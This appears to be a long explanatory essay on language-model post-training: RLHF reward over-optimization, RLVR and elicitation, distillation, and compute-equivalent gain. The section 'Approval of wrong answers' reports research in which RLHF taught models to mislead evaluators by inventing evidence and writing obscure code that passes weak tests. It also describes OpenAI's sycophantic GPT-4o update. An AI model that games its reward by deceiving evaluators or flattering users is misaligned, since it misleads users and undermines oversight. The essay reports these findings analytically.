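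Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but over-optimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization can begin before training has finished its first pass through the comparisons. Policy size does matter with these methods, perhaps because the policy must also serve as the reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result that a 6.9B model over-optimizes less than a 1B model under such methods, and smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

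### Returns to more RLHF

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the same question on ordinary benchmarks. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters. Most runs started from a supervised fine-tuned 9B model, which averaged 50.7% on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. These are the averages after PPO.

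| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 32B | 53.5% | 53.6% |

The combination that used the most compute gained 2.9 points. Four answers per prompt were enough for most of that gain, and generating four times as many added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. On MMLU, the test that depends most on pretraining, the combination that used the most compute lowered the score from 71.4% to 69.4%. The 32B reward model helped on reasoning tasks, but the 9B one did better on AlignBench, a test of open-ended chat. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

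Adding more prompts did little to improve results. The researchers had over 200,000 prompts, and benchmark scores rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly flat while the reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that increasing the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made results noticeably worse, which suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

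With the 32B reward model, RLHF added 4.4 points on reasoning tests to the 9B policy but only 1.9 to the 200B policy. This narrowed the gap between them, whereas RLHF had widened the gap between small and large models in the Reddit experiment and in Anthropic's tests.

Stiennon and colleagues gave each policy a reward model of its own size, while Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, so their largest policy was trained with a much smaller one. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the gain also shrank as policies grew when the reward model had 200B parameters. Larger policies may have fewer mistakes left that this training can fix. Whatever the cause, the gap narrowed by 2.5 points, so the 9B policy would catch up only if it started within 2.5 points of a model 22 times its size.

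Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, possibly because reward models are inaccurate. Their reward models also learned from correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so better human raters alone might not make RLHF scale more efficiently.

### Approval of wrong answers

In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold reward is correct by definition, but real people make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit those mistakes.

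In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide whether its answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote. Each task had 250 questions, and the models had about 7B parameters. The researchers ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

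| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The reading model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong choice. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

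Three minutes is very little for a passage of that length, and people with more time would surely have caught more errors. The programming result also comes from only ten people. But evaluators tried no less hard after RLHF, spending slightly longer on the programs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540.

Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to GPT-3, but some of its lead may have come from answers that only looked better. Wen and colleagues' figures can't show how much, because their tasks were much harder to check than a typical customer's request for ideas or a short piece of writing.

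OpenAI had a similar problem with a released product. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

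OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the update did well on benchmarks, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the benchmark and user results. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

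GPT-4o was far more capable than Wen and colleagues' 7B models, so greater capability evidently doesn't prevent this. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real users, and even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded flattery wherever users rated it highly.

### Loss of diversity

RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on 7B LLaMA models, using GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. The researchers then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. The RLHF models' answers were substantially less varied, and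 on some measures even their answers to different prompts were more alike.

The RLHF objective almost automatically makes a model's answers less varied. It scores one answer at a time, so a model gets no reward for having a second good answer that differs from the first. This hardly matters for a factual question, but it is a loss for someone who wants ten story ideas or plans to sample many answers and keep the best.

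Some of the loss in output diversity is avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that raised diversity over ordinary RLHF by 18% for a 1B Llama model and 14% for a 3B one, while keeping a good balance between diversity and answer quality.

### Attempts to move the limit

The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ random answers beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only some share $p$ of them is relevant to a given prompt. With a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in true reward can't exceed

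$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Whichever is scarcer, optimization or data, sets the limit, and both pay off slowly.

The theory is simplified, but it fitted the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70B model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion in total. A curve in plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well and would require about 150 million. Either number would be too expensive to collect from human labelers.

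In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges to pick the better of two stories. They rated the results with a 32B gold model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The ratings use chess's Elo scale, and each is the average of a run's five best points.

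| Model that writes | Judge | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 |

Replacing the 4B judge with a 14B one improved the 4B writer about as much as doubling the writer's size did. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing that better feedback can substitute for a larger model. But size still helped, since the 8B writer was far ahead of the 4B writer when both were tuned with the same judge.

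It is also unclear whether people would agree with these ratings. In the run where both models had 4B parameters, 94% of the stories at the rating peak began with the same line. The gold model compares stories two at a time, so its ratings cannot account for this repetition.

A more accurate judge did not always train a better writer. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight pairings they trained a lower-rated writer than judges that answered at once. When another model compared some of the resulting stories, it found no clear difference. One reasoning judge trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Under reasoning judges, the 8B writer peaked at around step 130, compared with 320 for the 4B writer. Larger policies may exploit a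 judge's weaknesses sooner, although Gao and colleagues saw no such difference between their two policy sizes.

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses over-optimization more directly, because the reward model is then trained on the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when $k$ is large. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle with a large gold model in place of human labelers. This setup can measure how well new data corrects the proxy, but it leaves out labelers' errors. Thumbs-up ratings also gave GPT-4o fresh feedback, but they seem to have made the model worse.

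Automatic checks avoid human judgment altogether. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But the check has to be thorough. Their misleading programming model had also trained on an automatic reward, which it earned by passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. They designed this reward to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Automatic checks also don't exist for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

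### Human judgment or model size

The limit in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learns from. Human error played no part, since a gold model supplied all the labels and its labels were consistent. Developers can raise the limit by increasing both model size and data, but it rises logarithmically.

The errors that Wen and colleagues measured come from the limits of human judgment. A larger reward model would predict people's approval more accurately, including their mistakes, and a larger policy might get better at winning undeserved approval. Giving evaluators more time or a reliable way to check answers would help more than adding parameters. Human judgment was also the main problem with the GPT-4o update, although OpenAI's weighting of the different rewards was partly at fault. The loss of diversity has little to do with either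 limit, because it results from rewarding answers one at a time.

It is harder to tell what caused the flat returns that Hou and colleagues found, because their reward models combined human preferences with answers checked for correctness. A larger reward model did help in their reasoning tests and in Raychev and colleagues' story writing, but in those cases the small policy was learning from a larger network, which the developer still needed, though only during training.

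## Does post-training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach by prompting. OpenAI reasoned that tuning could teach the model little new because it used far less compute and data than pretraining. Bringing out an ability that a base model has but rarely shows is called elicitation.

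If tuning only brings out existing abilities, a small model could replace a large one only on tasks that the small base model can already do, at least occasionally. In the invented 100-question test, no amount of tuning could get the small model past the 50 answers its parameters encoded. If tuning can also add abilities, a developer might hope to keep training a small model until it caught up with an untuned large one, or even a tuned one.

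### How little training is enough

One way to test OpenAI's suggestion is to tune a model very little and see how well it performs. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 43%. The paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

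In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested URIAL, a method that requires no training. It puts general instructions and three fixed sample exchanges before the user's question. GPT-4 rated some base models prompted this way about as highly as tuned versions of the same models. The researchers also compared tuned and base models token by token. At most positions, both ranked the same next token highest, and many of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers.

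Both experiments relied mainly on judgments of open-ended answers, which reward style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tests with known answers instead. A handful of examples taught a model the style of a mathematical solution, but its accuracy kept rising along a power law as the number of examples grew. Tuning also made models better at using new facts in multi-step questions. LIMA's conclusion therefore seems right about style but too broad to cover reasoning. The power law doesn't prove that tuning created the reasoning ability, though, since more examples might also elicit an existing ability more reliably.

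The smallest intervention so far came from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and changed each of its weight matrices $W$ only by adding

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. Training 13 such numbers by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

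Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have had the ability already. But the starting model had been through instruction tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence about a raw base model. The 15-point gain also depends on the test setup. In a second set of results, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before the 13 parameters are trained and 91.8% after, a gain of only 3.6 points.

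Harder tests and a different starting model required larger updates. On average across six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the improvement from full training. Training the same number of parameters in a mathematics version of the 7B model gave only 29%. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need smaller updates to approach their best performance, which suggests that it is easier to bring out existing abilities in larger models.

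### Learning from a larger model's answers

A developer can also train a small model on answers written by a larger one. This is called distillation, and it might give the small model abilities that its own pretraining didn't provide.

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested models of 1.5B to 13B parameters that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The imitators had learned to sound confident and well organized, and the crowd workers often missed their errors. The paper concluded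 that building better base models would help more than collecting more answers to imitate.

Two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a much better result. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained R1, a 671B mixture-of-experts model, to write long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. A 32B model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. A 32B base model that DeepSeek instead trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

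Several differences between the experiments help reconcile the two results. ChatGPT's responses mostly gave the imitation models finished answers, while R1's included the intermediate steps. General methods can also solve mathematics problems but can't supply obscure facts. Finally, DeepSeek used a stronger base model and far more data on the skill it was testing.

Distillation is probably the best case for replacing a large model with a small one, but it still requires someone to train the large one. Size also mattered among models trained on the same examples. On the same competition, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 28.9% at 1.5B, 55.5% at 7B, 69.7% at 14B and 72.6% at 32B. Going from 14B to 32B added only about three points, so on this test a 14B model could nearly replace a 32B one with the same tuning, but a 1.5B model could not.

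### Counting attempts

Reinforcement learning without a teacher is a harder case, because all the answers a model learns from are its own. To find out whether this adds abilities, researchers usually compare the tuned model with its base at pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

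Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model can solve 80 of them, but has only a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. After RLVR, the model has a 70% chance per attempt on 60 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

With one attempt, the tuned model is ten times better. The base model overtakes it at 28 attempts, and by 100 it has solved almost every problem it can. Tuning has made success far more likely on 60 problems and eliminated it on 20. The tuned model is clearly the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, particularly since pass@k counts a correct answer even when the user can't tell which one it is.

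Real models behave much like this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7B to 32B with their RLVR versions in mathematics, and also tested programming and questions about images. The tuned models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics test, a 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its tuned version. On a 2024 competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its tuned version could.

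A base model might get some of these answers by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of them, with at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test. The researchers also raised the randomness of the tuned model's sampling to match the base model's, but this helped only slightly, so the loss of variety explains only part of the crossover.

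In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, and all left single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's 256-attempt accuracy. Even if RLVR can't exceed that level, it was still far from reaching it. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, however, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

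Yue and colleagues' paper was a best-paper runner-up at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and later experiments have repeated its main finding on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before RLVR and right after it. The original model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and a single random attempt was right about 24% of the time.

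### The case for new abilities

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was that they had tested models with too little reinforcement learning. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the tuned model succeeded where the starting model failed every attempt. The gains at large $k$ were greatest where the starting model was weak, as on unfamiliar logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests where the starting model already did well, the tuned model's advantage disappeared with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

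Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined a successor, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models of 1.5B to 32B. The study gave each model eight attempts per problem and divided the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, or giving an answer before running out of tokens;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

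Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, about 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Much of this gain disappears when the starting model gets more tokens. On problems where tuning had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the tuned models 68%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. For ProRL v2, finishing accounted for the whole gain in physics at the token limit used in training.

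This is strong evidence that tuning doesn't greatly widen the range of physics and mathematics problems a model can solve. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a tuned model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. The evidence doesn't test ProRL's most striking claim, which was about logic puzzles. All 20 models also started from models that already wrote long reasoning, many of them distilled from a stronger one, so much of the available improvement may have come earlier.

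*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite conclusion for an agent that searches documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. The researchers took this as evidence that training had done more than "sharpening", which means making existing correct answers more likely. But the invented example above shows the same pattern with sharpening alone. The tuned model solves 55% of the problems in two attempts and the base model solves 45% in sixteen, although the base model can solve every problem the tuned one can, given enough attempts. Sixteen attempts are therefore too few to show whether training added abilities or only sharpened existing ones.

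Looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, that were not appreciably active early in RLVR but were active by the end. The paper calls this direct evidence of new reasoning behavior, and it does suggest that training did more than strengthen features that were already active. But a new feature may not let the model solve any problem that it couldn't already solve in another way.

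### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a 4B base model and its RLVR-tuned version on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote each answer, but at every position they compared the two models' top-ranked tokens and inserted the tuned model's token wherever the two differed.

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
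|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with its own preferred token where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the tuned model's token where the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Tuned model | 19.3% |

The tuned model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. Forcing a single opening word recovered 35% of the gain, with no training and no help from the tuned model. That part of the gain was plainly elicitation, and a user who knew which word to force could have obtained it without RLVR.

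The rest is harder to classify. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could evidently carry out most of the steps. But it failed to identify where to change course, and its own preferred tokens at those positions helped much less than the tuned model's. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit. RLVR had taught the model to make decisions that depended on the problem, which seems more like a skill than a style.

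The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the tuned model. Zhang and colleagues thus showed that higher accuracy doesn't have to bring the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. But their method doesn't save money, because both models have to run at every step.

### Twenty steps in a row

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.1^{20}$, or $10^{-20}$, which is too low to expect even one success in any practical number of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

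Training made the model more reliable at individual steps it already got right one time in ten. As a result, its pass@k on whole problems rose from zero to a substantial score at any practical k, which can also be described as a new ability. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference hardly matters to a user who needs the problem solved.

If small improvements in accuracy on each step can produce large improvements on whole problems, the set of problems that a base model solves in 256 attempts is not a firm limit on what post-training can achieve. But the same effect magnifies the advantage of a better base model. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of solving a 20-step problem is 82%, more than double the chance at 95%. A larger model that ended its training at 99% would still be far ahead of a small one at 95%.

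RLVR also can't directly train a model on a problem that it solves once in $10^{20}$ attempts, because the model would never receive a reward. The model would have to learn the steps on shorter problems, then combine them. Several experiments have tested whether models can do this, and the results conflict.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$, and that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. After reinforcement learning, models handled larger sets of numbers, as well as expressions with structures they had not seen in training,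 though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem required both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining steps to problems with three to five parts, but only if supervised fine-tuning had first included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

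Qu offers a sensible way to reconcile these findings by asking whether the base model, before training, can produce a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when someone else arranges the steps. If it can do both, reinforcement learning amplifies the solutions. If it can do the steps but never combines them, it may first need examples of combining them. If it can't do the steps, it needs more pretraining or supervised data. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps fixed this.

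The stages before reinforcement learning matter too. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues in which applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models raised scores even with many attempts. In the same study, the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what the models could already do. A crossover at large $k$ may therefore depend partly on how developers order the training stages.

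*Composition-RL* (2026) lets us compare the effects of practice and model size. It trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Reinforcement learning on single problems | Reinforcement learning on joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
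| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

After training on joined problems, the 4B model easily beat the 8B and 30B models trained on single problems, and came within a point of the 14B model. When the larger models also trained on joined problems, all three beat the 4B model, but its gap to the 14B model shrank from 30 points to 11. This is one of the better results for small models, although the test closely resembles the training.

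### How much a few bits matter

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes opened a wider debate by arguing that language models still get most of their ability from imitation, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and comparatively little from RLVR. He didn't deny that RLVR is useful.

One of his arguments is that RLVR gives a model far less information than imitation does. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the answer, while imitation gives the model something to learn from every token. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.25, each one carries two bits, so 6,500 tokens of text carry about 13,000 bits. Byrnes suggested that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information in training even if it used half the compute.

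He also measured, in bits, how far each stage narrows down the possible outputs, counting one bit for each doubling of the chance of success. Suppose a random network has a $10^{-100}$ chance of completing a task, imitation raises it to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. Imitation then contributes 322 bits and RLVR about 10. The numbers are invented, but they show how a stage that accounts for only 3% of the bits can still make a useless model useful.

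One objection is that some bits are far more valuable than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia, like which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a general method for working through problems might take few bits to describe and be far more useful. Critics also argued that developers wouldn't spend heavily on reinforcement learning if it did so little. Byrnes replied that RLVR is a small change that happens to improve exactly what companies care about, and that they would use imitation instead if they had a stronger model to imitate.

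The 13-parameter experiment supports both sides. The entire update was 208 bits, which fits Byrnes's view that the model had learned nearly everything beforehand. But it also removed well over half of the model's errors on GSM8K, at least in the more favorable test setup. Morris and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works with so few parameters because its signal, though sparse, is clean. Supervised training, by contrast, makes the model learn every detail of a correct demonstration, including the many that have nothing to do with why it is correct.

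Byrnes also cited the models' written reasoning, which is still mostly readable. A reward for correct final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in good English, so if RLVR had transformed these models, one would expect stranger text by now. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as critics noted, a model could use familiar words while the computation behind them changed a great deal.

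A developer can't decide whether to buy a larger model by counting bits, because a bigger network and a round of RLVR might raise the success rate by the same amount while adding very different amounts of information. The argument is more useful for judging where RLVR is likely to help. If RLVR mostly selects among things a model has already learned, a small model will gain most where its pretraining was already good, and least where the large model's advantage is knowledge.

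### When the base model hardly ever succeeds

Very small models show the ceiling most clearly. The commonest RLVR algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward and every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

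*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) reports this kind of difficulty with a 135M-parameter model trained on a single graphics processor. Before RLVR, the model solved 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems (1.8%). If it had a 1.8% chance of solving each problem, about 86% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. After RLVR, the model solved 21 problems with shorter answers and 16 with longer ones.

These were single runs, and differences of three or eight problems could easily be chance, so they show that RLVR failed to help but not that it harmed the model. Li suspects a shortage of rewards but notes that the training settings or trouble extracting the final answers could also explain the result. The model had seen only 13 billion tokens in pretraining, compared with 600 billion for SmolLM, a stronger public model of the same size, so its small size wasn't the only reason it was weak.

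Help from a stronger model can get training started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7B or 8B parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find out which problems it could solve. The stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the tested model's ability, and the tested model trained on these before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points.

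This is the strongest recent evidence that a model can move past the limit Yue and colleagues described. There were very few teacher solutions compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so reinforcement learning must have produced much of the gain. But the teacher supplied the first step exactly where the model had none, so the result is a success for teacher solutions and RLVR combined, not for RLVR alone.

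In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) separated the two ingredients in a 0.5B model, using combinatorics and probability problems. Many of the sample solutions came from a 32B model, 64 times as large.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | OpenMathReasoning | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction tuning | 24.7% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
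| Several solutions per problem, supervised | 23.2% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Both, with more attempts on hard problems | 40.7% | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

Neither ingredient did much alone, but together they raised accuracy by an average factor of 3.76. Chen and colleagues explain that several different solutions to the same problem make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. They estimate that a model with a 0.1% success rate might need 10,000 or more attempts per problem to learn steadily. The model improved at the kind of mathematics that the larger model had demonstrated, but not noticeably at reasoning in general. Its score on a broader collection of reasoning puzzles rose from 6.0% to 6.8%, well within the margin of error.

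## How much pretraining is post-training worth?

OpenAI compared a small amount of tuning with a hundredfold increase in model size, and the tuned model did better. Other researchers have tried to quantify such comparisons by estimating how much more pretraining compute would bring the same improvement as a given technique. They call this the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score after a technique is applied. If $C'$ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score, the CEG is $C'/C$.

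Scores on many tests rise by a roughly constant number of points each time compute grows tenfold. If a tenfold increase adds $s$ points and the technique adds $\Delta$ points, then

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/s}.$$

Suppose using ten times as much pretraining compute adds 10 points and a technique adds 7. The technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is $10^{0.7}$, or about 5, so a developer without the technique would need about five times as much pretraining compute to gain the same 7 points.

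The result depends heavily on $s$. If ten times as much pretraining compute added only 2 points, the same 7-point improvement would have a CEG of $10^{3.5}$, or about 3,200. A huge CEG can mean that a technique helps a lot, or that more pretraining hardly helps on that test.

### Estimates from published scores

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on experiments in other papers. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the CEG. In one case, a 6B version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This beat a 175B version fine-tuned to write solutions directly. They estimate that the 175B model took 26 times as much compute to train, so verification has a CEG of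 at least 26.

When they found no such pair, they interpolated. For example, a verifier trained on people's checks of each reasoning step raised accuracy 8 points more than one trained only on final answers. On the same test, 200 times as much pretraining had raised accuracy by 20 points, from 52% to 72%, so the CEG is about $200^{8/20}$, or 8.

They sorted the techniques into five types.

| Type | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
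|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
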